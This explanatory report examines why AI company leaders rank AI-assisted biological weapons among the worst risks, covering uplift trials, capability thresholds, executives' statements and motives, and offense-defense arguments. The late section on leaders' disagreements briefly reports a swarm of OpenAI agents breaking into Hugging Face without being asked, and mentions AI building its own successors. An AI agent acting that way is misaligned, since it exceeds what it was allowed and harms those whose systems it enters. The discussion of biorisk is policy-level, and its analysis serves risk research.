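# Why AI developers rank biological misuse among the worst risks of AI, and how it compares with nuclear risk

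## What biological misuse, uplift and catastrophic harm mean

Biological misuse of artificial intelligence is the deliberate use of an AI model to help make, obtain or release a biological agent, meaning a virus, bacterium or toxin that can sicken or kill people, animals or crops. The models are mostly large language models, which power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They learn from very large amounts of text, including scientific papers. They answer questions in ordinary language and increasingly carry out long tasks with software tools. Leaders of the companies that build them rank help with biological weapons among the worst things their products could do, and often compare the danger to that of nuclear weapons.

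OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, a plan for using AI to strengthen defenses against disease, uses the term "biological threats" to cover natural outbreaks and accidental releases as well as deliberate misuse. Misuse is hard to separate from legitimate work because so much biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both good and harm. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask a model the same question in the same words. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked because it was concerned about dual-use abilities.

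### From intention to release

A biological attack has five broad stages: someone must intend mass harm, plan how to cause it, acquire what the plan requires, produce the agent, and release it. Failure at any stage stops the attack. A language model can't do the physical work and doesn't normally create the intent to kill, so it is most likely to contribute by explaining, planning, and advising someone whose work has gone wrong.

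Because every stage must succeed, the chances multiply. Take some invented figures for a person who already has the intention: 80% for planning, 30% for acquisition, 10% for production and 50% for release. The product is 1.2%. A model that makes good planning certain raises the total only to 1.5%, since planning was never the main obstacle. A model that lifts production from 10% to 30% triples the total, to 3.6%. If any stage stays at zero, perfect help with all the others is worth nothing. So a model could write very impressive plans and add little real danger, or help modestly with the hardest step and add a lot. (The arithmetic is too neat in one respect. People can try again after a failure, so patience improves the odds.)

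Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports pre-release tests of the two models, describes the real processes involved in biological misuse as dependent on both knowledge and skill, prone to failure and full of bottlenecks. The company therefore studies whether a model can help someone through a long chain of tasks, and puts less weight on single questions and answers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) applies the same logic to entirely new weapons, which would require a well-resourced attempt, successful development, and then deliberate or accidental use. The company considers each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely.

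### Who might attack, and what they lack

The same answer from a model helps some people more than others. A novice, a person with little or no laboratory training in biology, lacks knowledge, practical skill, usually equipment, and the judgment to notice when advice is wrong. That last gap is easy to underestimate. When Anthropic had experts and non-experts probe Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. But novices are by far the largest group, and the Anthropic risk report warns that a capable enough model "could raise novices to the level of experts."

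A trained scientist has hands-on experience that a novice lacks, and often has lawful access to a laboratory. But expertise in biology is narrow, and an attack would probably require skills from several fields. A scientist working alone lacks the skills outside their own field and cannot consult colleagues without arousing suspicion. Nearly all scientists also have no intention of causing harm, which is probably the main reason so few people with relevant training have ever been dangerous.

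Organized groups, such as terrorist organizations, can have money, time and several people to do the work, but they tend to lack the right specialists. Each person they recruit adds to the risk that someone will make a mistake or go to the police. A model that answers specialist questions would let a group recruit fewer people.

A state can have laboratories, staff, money and years to work in secret, so it has the least to gain from help with known agents. But even a state may lack the few people in the world who could design a new weapon. States also have reasons for restraint, since treaties ban these weapons and a contagious disease can spread back to the country that released it. Still, several states likely maintain active offensive biological and chemical programs, according to the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites.

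Help for novices would mostly increase the number of people able to attempt an attack, while help for groups and states that already have money and staff would mostly increase how bad an attack could be. Evidence about one kind of help is only weak evidence about the other.

### Written and tacit knowledge

Written knowledge is what a person can learn from a page, such as facts, quantities and the order of steps. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. Two cooks can follow the same bread recipe and bake very different loaves because one has learned how the dough should feel. Laboratory biology also depends on tacit knowledge, which is why students spend years working in the lab beside someone more experienced.

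Models hold a great deal of written knowledge, but experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge, the kind usually learned through practice, matters. Anthropic names that disagreement as one reason it cannot say how far its test results carry over to a real project lasting months. If the necessary skill comes only from practice, a novice with flawless instructions will still fail, and high scores on written tests overstate the danger. Some argue in reply that a person can ask a model questions, which they can't do with a manual. They can describe a failed result or show a picture of it and ask what went wrong, and answering such questions is a good part of a supervisor's job. Some supposedly tacit knowledge may also be knowledge that nobody bothered to write down.

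No written exam can settle this. The relevant evidence comes from watching beginners attempt physical laboratory work, with and without a model.

### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with the internet and other existing resources alone. An alarming answer from a model is therefore not evidence of uplift by itself, because the user might have found the same information with a search engine. To measure uplift, researchers need to compare people who use the model with a control group that attempts the same task without it. In a randomized controlled trial, researchers assign people to the two groups by chance, so that access to the model is the only systematic difference between them.

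In an invented example, 4% of the control group and 8% of the group with AI succeed. The ratio is 2, and the gain is 4 percentage points. Reports often give only one of these figures, and either can mislead on its own.

A ratio of 2 also describes a rise from one in a million to two in a million, which might never produce an extra success. With 100 attempts, a gain of 4 points means about four more successes, so the gain shows how much danger AI has added. A rise from 50% to 54% is also a gain of 4 points, but the ratio is only 1.08 because most of those who succeed could have done so without the model. The ratio shows how far the danger depends on AI, which accounts for about 7% of the successes in this case (4 of every 54) and half in the first example (4 of every 8).

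In a small trial, luck could easily produce the gap between 4% and 8%. With 50 people in each group, those rates are two successes and four. Neither figure includes the people who would attempt an attack only because a model made it look feasible.

Anthropic's risk report describes a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had the internet, and the other group also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Graders gave the control group's plans an average score of 25%, while plans written with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, a ratio of about 2.5 and a gain of 38 points. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures. Of the five stages, the trial measured uplift only in planning, and nobody can convert that ratio into one for completed attacks. The control group's score also limits how high the ratio can go. Because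 that score was 25%, even perfect plans could not have pushed the ratio above 4.

The choice of comparison matters just as much. The control group in that trial had the internet but no Claude model. For its threshold on new weapons, discussed below, Anthropic instead suggests a comparison with an imagined world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A developer could also compare a new model with its rivals' current models, which would usually show a much smaller difference. Anthropic's risk report separates these last two ideas. "Marginal" risk is what its systems add to the risk that other developers' systems already pose. "Absolute" risk is the risk if the whole industry behaved as Anthropic does, and it can be high even when a model adds almost no marginal risk.

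### How many deaths make a catastrophe

Companies, legislators and forecasters all use the word "catastrophic", but they mean very different amounts of harm by it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's 2025 policy for dangerous model abilities, defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. An attack that killed few people but closed ports and schools for months could therefore qualify on economic losses alone.

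California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets a far lower bar for catastrophic risk, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Laws of this kind have started to shape company documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, defines "systemic risk" to include "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" from developing, storing, using or deploying the company's most advanced models, which is close to SB 53's wording.

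Anthropic has declined to adopt any statutory figure in its main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning, and gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. For new chemical and biological weapons, its yardstick is consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. The estimates it quotes for that pandemic include 7 to 13 million excess deaths and, for the United States alone, about $16 trillion in total harm. An event could meet OpenAI's threshold and still cause only a thousandth as many deaths as COVID-19.

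Surveys use still other definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that collects and studies predictions, counted an event as a catastrophe in its 2022 tournament only if it killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years. In a 2025 survey on AI and biology, the same institute asked about human-caused epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths. A tenth of humanity is more than ten million times California's threshold of 50 people. A forecast of "catastrophe" means little without its threshold, because two experts who agree about the risks can give very different probabilities if they define the word differently.

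### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold describes in advance an ability that would call for stronger protections once a model has it. Anthropic published its first set of thresholds in 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, the company originally attached required safeguards to each threshold and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. Since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

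Two of its thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, concern chemical and biological weapons. The company used to include radiological and nuclear weapons in the category, but left them out of its February risk report because access to materials is more of a constraint on those weapons. The wording below comes from version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026.

A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, known weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. This group includes many novices, such as engineers who have never worked in a biology laboratory, but also biology graduates who have. The definition sets no number of deaths and no minimum uplift, so whether a model reaches CB-1 depends largely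 on how the company interprets "significantly" and "serious."

A model reaches CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programs. With the model, that team could design and deploy a new agent from start to finish. Without it, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Both thresholds depend on what a model can do, whether or not anyone has misused it. Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

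Anthropic revised the wording of CB-2, its new-weapons threshold, in May 2026. The February version required significant help for moderately resourced actors, with potential damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Damage on the scale of COVID-19 is now enough, which makes the threshold easier to reach. But the model must now replace a rare specialist rather than just help significantly, which makes it harder to reach. A statement from early 2026 that a model fell short of the threshold therefore doesn't mean quite the same thing as one made in the autumn.

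OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) makes a similar distinction. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open unprecedented new ones. High roughly corresponds to CB-1 and Critical to CB-2, though OpenAI applies the same two levels to other dangers, including cyberattacks. These definitions may change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework after one of its models came close to the Critical level for cyberattacks.

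## What company leaders have said, and whether their motives discount it

Company policies define which abilities would make a model dangerous. The evidence of how worried company leaders are comes from what they have said in hearings, essays and interviews since 2023. Chief executives have a product to sell, but they see models before release, along with test results that outsiders never see, so they know better than almost anyone what a model can do. The danger also depends on how many people want to commit mass murder and how often beginners fail at laboratory work, and chief executives have no special knowledge of either.

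### Two Senate hearings in 2023

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, brought up biology at a US Senate hearing in May 2023 only after Senator Jon Ossoff asked which abilities in a model concerned him. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Altman first named the ability to manipulate people's behavior or beliefs, then said that a model able to help create "novel biological agents" would be "a great threshold" for regulation. He said he was speaking "in the spirit of just opining." At the same hearing, he said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, which Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* called "pretty vague."

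Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, was far more specific that July. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he sorted AI's risks by date. Bias, privacy and misinformation were problems already. Loss of control over autonomous systems lay further off. In between, two to three years away, he put misuse for large-scale destruction, "particularly in the domain of biology." (He had also signed that year's Statement on AI Risk, which set extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.)

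Amodei based the forecast on a six-month study with biosecurity experts. They examined whether AI models could supply the steps in a biological attack that require specialist knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks. The models of 2023 could supply some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably." Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years unless companies and governments put guardrails in place. He only outlined the findings in public and offered senators a private briefing on the rest, so the public could not check them.

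When Amodei gave his forecast aloud at the hearing, he left out the condition that the danger depended on guardrails being absent, though he mentioned Anthropic's own safeguards. He still called the models' help incomplete and unreliable, and still spoke of a substantial risk. Senator Richard Blumenthal had opened the hearing by saying that several witnesses had put the timeline at two years and that it might be shorter (Hendrix, 2023, *Senate Hearing on Principles for AI Regulation*).

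Amodei told Congress that the United States should secure the supply chain for AI, from chipmaking equipment to the trained models on companies' servers. He also said that new models should have to pass safety tests before release, with national security risks such as biology tested first, and that the government should fund research on how to test models, preferably through NIST, its standards agency. He told the senators that strict tests might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome."

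### Warnings from 2025 to early 2026

Two years later, companies were warning about biological risks from their own products. In June 2025, OpenAI said that its next generation of models could significantly increase the risk of biological weapons development, even by people with no scientific background, according to Fortune (2025). Altman also told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that someone could misuse AI to engineer a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, Storyboard18 reported.

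Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, described the danger more broadly, in terms that cover cyberattacks as well as biological weapons. In a June 2025 CNN interview carried by Egypt Independent, he said he was more concerned about misuse, and about weak control over autonomous models, than about AI taking jobs. He warned that someone with bad intentions could turn the technology to "a harmful end," and asked how to keep such people away from the most powerful systems. In Time's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, he again began with bad actors when asked for his worst case.

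Amodei made his fullest statement in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay published on January 26, 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. "Biology is by far the area I'm most worried about," Amodei wrote in a chapter on people who use AI to destroy, where he was comparing biology with cyberattacks, chemical weapons and nuclear technology. He discussed AI systems that turn against humanity and people who use AI to seize power in separate chapters, and did not rank biology above either.

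Near the start he warned that "nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood," but he was firmer about biology. Although he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one became widely possible, he saw "a serious risk of a major attack" over a few years and across millions of people, and thought it might kill millions. He wrote that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements showed that models might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas, though he did not say what the likelihood was to begin with.

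Amodei wanted AI companies to keep blocking dangerous answers, and governments to start with laws that make companies disclose their risks and safety practices. He thought the time for a targeted law on biological weapons might be "approaching soon." He also supported mandatory screening of DNA orders and investment in vaccines, air purification and early detection of outbreaks.

In April 2026, at an event that OpenAI published as *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026), Altman said he expected cyberattacks to become "a huge issue" and also predicted "a bio version of this." Companies had usually responded to the biological risk by trying to stop their own models from helping, but Altman doubted that this would be enough: "Someone at some point is gonna use some model to develop a pathogen." This prediction is unconditional, which makes it bolder than anything in Amodei's essay,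 though a person can develop a pathogen without managing to start a pandemic. Altman therefore mainly wanted society to build detection systems and treatments it could deploy quickly, though he said that companies still had to build safe systems.

### The June 2026 letter

On June 4, 2026, leaders of rival AI companies signed *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), an open letter calling on legislators to regulate the sale of made-to-order DNA and RNA. The signatories included Hassabis, Altman, Amodei, Microsoft AI chief executive Mustafa Suleyman and Meta chief AI officer Alexandr Wang. The foundation, a conservative-leaning think tank, organized the letter with the nonpartisan Institute for Progress.

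The signatories wrote that AI systems now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. They called the evidence on what this means for present threats "genuinely mixed." They were concerned about the trend, and saw "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers that have kept bad actors from biological weapons "will meaningfully erode."

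Press accounts were less careful. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, quoted the "real possibility" passage accurately, but under a headline in which the leaders warn that AI "is making it too easy to design and create bioweapons." Semafor reported that the leaders had called for laws to prevent the use of AI to create such weapons, but the letter contains no request for any law on AI.

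The signatories asked for a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA, and makers of the machines that produce them, to check orders for dangerous sequences and verify that customers are legitimate. Sellers would also keep records so that investigators could trace a dangerous order that screening missed. The signatories wanted Congress to act within the session and suggested that states consider their own rules. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had already introduced a bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in February.

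All of this would cost AI companies nothing, because the duties would fall on another industry. The same month, Amodei's own essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asked for rules that would bind companies like his. He proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a model's release. He compared the models to aircraft, which must pass inspection before they carry passengers. He kept the nuclear comparison for a future time when the most powerful systems might look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials," which he said might come "relatively soon."

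### Where the leaders disagree

In *AI titans' biggest private fear*, published in July 2026, Axios reporters wrote that they ask almost every AI leader which risk worries them most, and that almost all privately name a killer pathogen that spreads too quietly, widely and quickly to stop. The reporters called this plausible but said it "isn't a likely scenario."

Private remarks are some evidence of what people believe, because those who expect no public credit have less reason to advertise, though remarks to Axios reporters are only partly private. Axios did not publish the names, the number of people it asked, or how many gave a different answer. The question could also lead people to pick the most frightening event they can picture, and a pathogen is easier to picture than a gradual loss of control.

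Leaders' written statements since then look different. In September, Altman named two ways AI could go very badly, Scribner (2026) reported in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*. They were humans losing control of AI and a single person, company or country gaining enormous power through it. He didn't name biology.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also turned to other dangers that month. He called for companies to slow down the improvement of their models because AI was increasingly building its own successors, and because in the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. The essay mentions bioterrorism briefly, in a list near the start. Amodei did not withdraw his January ranking, and the two essays are compatible, since neither reason for slowing down concerns deliberate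 misuse by people. Still, his emphasis shifted a long way in eight months, toward something that had just happened.

Altman and Amodei also differ over how much misuse the world should tolerate. In an October interview with Politico, Altman said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). He would not trade those benefits for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse. He made an exception for the worst risks and gave serious loss of control as his example. The reported remarks don't make clear whether that exception covers a biological attack, although it would be strange to group a pandemic with scams.

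It is fair to say that AI leaders rank biology among the worst risks. Amodei ranks it first when he compares forms of destructive misuse, as do most of the unnamed people who spoke to Axios, but Altman's public ranking does not put it first.

### The 2023 forecast, three years on

Amodei's two to three years ran from July 2025 to July 2026. He had forecast an ability and not an attack, so he could be right even if nobody ever used a model this way. (In January 2026 he wrote that attackers had already used language models, "just not with biology.")

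Companies began to act around the start of that period. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections because of its mid-2025 measurements. OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse websites and run code, as having "High" capability in biology. NTI's *Risky Business* explains that OpenAI gave this rating because it believed the system might meaningfully help novices create biological agents that cause severe harm. OpenAI could not rule out that possibility, and *Risky Business* describes its approach as precautionary.

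Halfway through the period his forecast covered, Amodei thought models were "likely now approaching" the point where, without safeguards, they could take someone with a science or engineering degree outside biology through the whole process of producing a weapon. In June 2026, about a month before the forecast's deadline, he still placed the danger slightly in the future, writing that biological risks "may soon follow" those already visible in cybersecurity. Anthropic does treat its recent models as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons, but a model can give significant help without filling in every missing piece.

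Amodei was right about the direction, but his full claim was probably somewhat early. This verdict is uncertain for two reasons. His forecast was about what would happen without guardrails, and the leading companies built them, so publicly available models are a poor test of it. Most of the evidence that he was right also consists of judgments by Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies are partly vouching for their own claims.

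### The objection from motive

A warning that a product could help kill millions is also a claim that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and investors and customers may hear it that way. Such a warning can also lead to rules that a company with thousands of staff can afford to follow but a start-up can't. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic's warnings and its support for regulation get the company "accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture." Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the industry they govern.

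Senator Josh Hawley voiced distrust of the largest companies at the 2023 hearing. According to Hendrix's transcript, he said he had no doubt that AI would be good for them and pointed out that several had invested in the smaller firms under discussion. His nightmare was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI and were "basically governments under themselves."

In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) mainly complained that Amodei "still wants it both ways": if he believed his warnings, he would stop his most advanced research. She noted that leading biologists called a voluntary halt to some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, and that the United Arab Emirates agreed to forgo uranium enrichment. She also mentioned Amodei's "tendency to exaggerate," citing his predictions about white-collar jobs. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI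 Scientist Warns of Bioweapons and Grid Attacks*, saw a similar contradiction at OpenAI, whose chief scientist published a warning about biological weapons in the same week that the company released GPT-6 Astra.

Olson wants the companies to act as though the warnings were true. That argument is in tension with the charge of hype, since someone who thinks the warnings are marketing should want less alarm.

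The incentive to burden open-weight rivals is easiest to see in the proposals. In 2023 Amodei listed open-source models among the ways bad actors might get a dangerous system. His 2026 plan would let the government reverse a model's release. Anthropic could comply by switching off access to a model on its own servers. A company that had published its model's files could not get them back, so it could safely publish only once it was sure of approval. There is a serious security argument for treating open-weight models differently, since anyone can alter them in private, but doing so also favors companies that keep their models closed.

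Critics less often mention another incentive, which is that the companies now offer defenses against the danger they describe. These defenses may be useful, and they look more valuable the more seriously people take the threat. OpenAI announced Rosalind Biodefense, a program for trusted developers of biodefense tools, in May 2026. Google DeepMind followed in July with a program to help governments and researchers prevent, detect and respond to biological threats, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026).

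### How well the replies hold up

Amodei explained in his testimony, before any senator could ask, why he builds a technology he fears. He gave three reasons: the benefits would be profound, giving up the technology would hand it to adversaries, and working at the frontier helps a company develop safety methods and see dangers coming. His position is coherent, but the same reasoning could justify building almost anything, so it does little to show that his fear is real.

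Costs are better evidence, because a company that wanted only publicity could issue warnings without spending money on safeguards. Amodei reports that the safety classifiers Anthropic uses to detect and block dangerous biological answers account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some Claude models. The block on biology queries at the launch of Fable 5 presumably also turned away paying scientists.

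But 5% is Anthropic's own figure, and the spending also protects the company from lawsuits and from the disgrace of having helped a mass murderer. It may reassure corporate customers too. Amodei worries that competitors will save money by dropping their classifiers, and he thinks government action may ultimately be necessary. An executive could say this out of sincere concern or to make rivals bear the same cost.

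Amodei answers the charge that regulation favors large firms by pointing out that the disclosure laws Anthropic supported exempt smaller companies that are unlikely to build the most advanced models. Stanciuc reported that an Anthropic spokesperson gave Politico a similar answer in October, saying that the company's proposed rules apply only to frontier models. These limits largely address the worry about start-ups, but they don't help a large developer that wants to publish its most capable model for anyone to download.

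People who leave the companies have less to gain from hype. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that a senior colleague publicly agreed with him. Coxon was talking about AI in general and warned specifically about systems that build their own successors, so his account is evidence that his colleagues are sincere, but he says little about biology.

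Sincere people can still be wrong. At the OpenAI event, Altman offered a reason to trust his side's instincts. He recalled that in early 2020 the company's researchers were tracking COVID-19 every day and planning to work from home, while a journalist mocked them for it. He thinks that working on exponential growth makes people quicker to recognize it. He may be right, but one correct call, picked out afterwards by the person who made it, is weak support.

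People usually cite the June letter against the claim that commercial motives explain the warnings, because many of its signatories sell no AI. They include David Baker, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and several former White House biosecurity officials. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the skeptical book *AI Snake Oil*, also signed, as did Aviya Skowron, head of policy at EleutherAI, a group known for open models. The chief executives of two DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, signed too, asking for a law that would regulate their own business.

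These names show that support for screening extends far beyond the AI industry. They are weaker evidence for the leaders' view of AI, because the Foundation for American Innovation letter presents screening as worthwhile whatever one thinks of AI, so Kapoor could sign it without changing his mind. The DNA companies have no reason to exaggerate what a chatbot can do, but they have an interest in the rule. Many of the largest sellers already screen voluntarily, and a legal requirement would impose the same cost on competitors that don't.

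People outside the companies disagree about the danger itself. In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments need clear triggers for action before a crisis. In September, MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* reported that quite a few scientists think existing measures are sufficient.

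## The argument for ranking biology first

Amodei's reasons for fearing biology most don't depend on his sincerity, and outsiders can check them. The argument that Amodei makes in *The Adolescence of Technology* has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability.
2. Few people have both.
3. A capable AI model can give the ability to people who already have the motive.
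4. Some biological agents spread by themselves, so a small release can grow into an epidemic.
5. Defenders act more slowly than such an agent spreads.
6. So even a very rare motive is enough for a serious risk of mass death.

Much of this argument is older than language models. Bill Joy was chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems when he wrote *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), a Wired essay that Amodei quotes at length. Joy pointed out that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, and that biological and chemical weapons programs had tended to be large. He thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would remove those obstacles, and called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction." He worried most that the products of these technologies could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also said the world was lucky that Theodore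 Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people in a 17-year bombing campaign, was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

Joy wrote in 2000 that such abuses were already "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups." In the 26 years since, no terrorist has started an epidemic. Two explanations fit this record. Would-be attackers may still have lacked know-how, which a good enough model could supply, or hardly anyone may have wanted to do it, in which case a model changes much less. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favors the first explanation and argues that large numbers of people would be motivated if the technology were widely available. Amodei also thinks missing ability is the main reason.

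### Motive and ability

A deliberate attack needs both motive and ability, almost by definition. The claim that few people have both is empirical, and Amodei also suggests that the two may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague today probably has a PhD in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. A "disturbed loner" who wants to kill strangers usually has none of these. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analyzing AI risks, describes people who know how to make a biological weapon and people who want to as two populations with little or no overlap. It credits the idea to Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk.

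Amodei concedes that many terrorists are fairly well educated. He replies that if an attack demands great skill, the people who succeed will be skilled even if most people with the motive are not. This reply is sound, but it also means that successful attacks can't confirm the correlation, because the attackers would be skilled either way. His best evidence is indirect. School shootings require little skill, and people with little skill commit them.

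Luca Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, assumed that biology experts are more likely than people with less training to attempt an attack with a virus. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), he built a numerical model of attacks by individuals or very small groups. He estimated that 3 in every 10 million biology PhDs with laboratory training would try to make a virus for an attack in a given year, compared with 3 in every 100 million people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. He gave the PhDs a rate ten times higher because they are more likely to think of a virus as a weapon, and because people are more likely to attempt something when they expect to succeed.

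The two views are compatible, since Amodei describes who wants to kill and Righetti estimates who would spend at least a month trying to do it in one particular way. The argument depends only on there being many people who have the motive but now lack the ability, even if ability and motive aren't negatively correlated. If Righetti is right that ability encourages people to try, a model could increase the number of attempts as well as the success rate, which would make the argument stronger.

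The premise that researchers can test most directly is that a model can supply the missing ability. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) says that cheaper synthetic DNA and standard laboratory supplies may have lowered the material barriers that once protected the public by default. If so, an attacker now has more to gain from good advice.

### Attack and defense in biology

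A contagious agent spreads without further effort from the attacker, while defenders have to detect it and then treat and vaccinate very large numbers of people. Amodei concludes that unless defenders respond extremely fast, much of the damage comes before their response can work.

Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 report, which Turner (2025) summarizes in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*. They identified four lasting imbalances that favor the attacker. Pathogens multiply faster than anyone can test, approve, make and distribute a vaccine. Attacks are cheap compared with defenses, which cost billions of dollars and need constant upkeep. Defenders must prepare for every agent, time and place an attacker might choose. Attackers can also fail repeatedly, while a single failure of defense could be catastrophic. The researchers also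 identified one advantage for defenders, who have far more money, better laboratories and open access to science, while attackers must work in secret.

The defenders' single advantage may have outweighed the attackers' four so far, given that nobody has carried out such an attack. The point about failure also seems overstated, since a botched plot can lead the police to the plotters, and a health service that misses a release can still contain the outbreak. The evidence on speed is much stronger, since COVID-19 killed millions even though vaccines arrived in record time.

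Attackers may already be ahead in biology, but AI won't necessarily put them further ahead. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that the useful question in computer security is whether and how AI shifts the balance between attack and defense, and the same is true in biology. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) finds "extraordinary promise for defense" in the same abilities that help attackers. Models can spot unusual patterns of disease, speed up the design of treatments, and help investigators tell a natural outbreak from a deliberate one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers have the advantage now and that AI may increase it, but treats how to steer the balance toward safety as an open question.

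AI will probably speed up the search for a vaccine more than its trials, manufacturing and distribution. Some defenses skip most of these steps. Air purification, which Amodei recommends, works against many airborne agents and can be installed before anyone knows which one to expect. The premise that defense is slower is therefore well supported for now, but investment could change that. Amodei agrees that future technology might shift the balance, though he expects little from defense until then.

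### Why biology ranks above cyberattacks

Amodei gives two reasons for worrying more about biology than about cyberattacks. Cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people, and they certainly wouldn't do so on the scale of a biological attack. Defenders also have at least some hope of keeping up with AI-led cyberattacks, or even getting ahead of them, if they invest properly.

Amodei ranks biology first because of how bad one attack could be and how hard it would be to stop, not because of how often attacks happen. Cyberattacks are clearly more frequent, since he reports that people had already used AI to carry them out on a large scale, including for state-sponsored espionage. Anthropic places the biological danger "firmly in the category of low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and says that its staff debate how large the risk is, and even whether anyone can estimate it meaningfully.

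The difference in deaths is the stronger of his two reasons. Joy likewise argued in 2000 that self-copying code can at worst disable a machine or a network, while self-copying organisms can do great damage in the physical world. A cyberattack on a hospital or a power grid can kill people, but its victims don't pass the harm on to their families and neighbors. A contagious pathogen spreads from person to person, so one release could kill millions.

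Experts disagree more about defense. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used simple mathematical models of conflict to study what happens as both sides invest more. They found that for attacks that exploit software flaws, growing investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. This makes sense if a program has a limited number of flaws, because defenders who search hard enough will find and fix most of them before an attacker does. Biology has no obvious equivalent, since nobody can patch the human body the way developers patch software.

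*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for managing advanced AI as a security problem, argues that attackers have significant advantages against critical infrastructure as well as in biology, because defenders must find every weakness, while an attacker needs only one they missed. If that is right, Amodei's contrast between biology and computers is weakest for power and water systems, where a cyberattack would be most likely to kill people.

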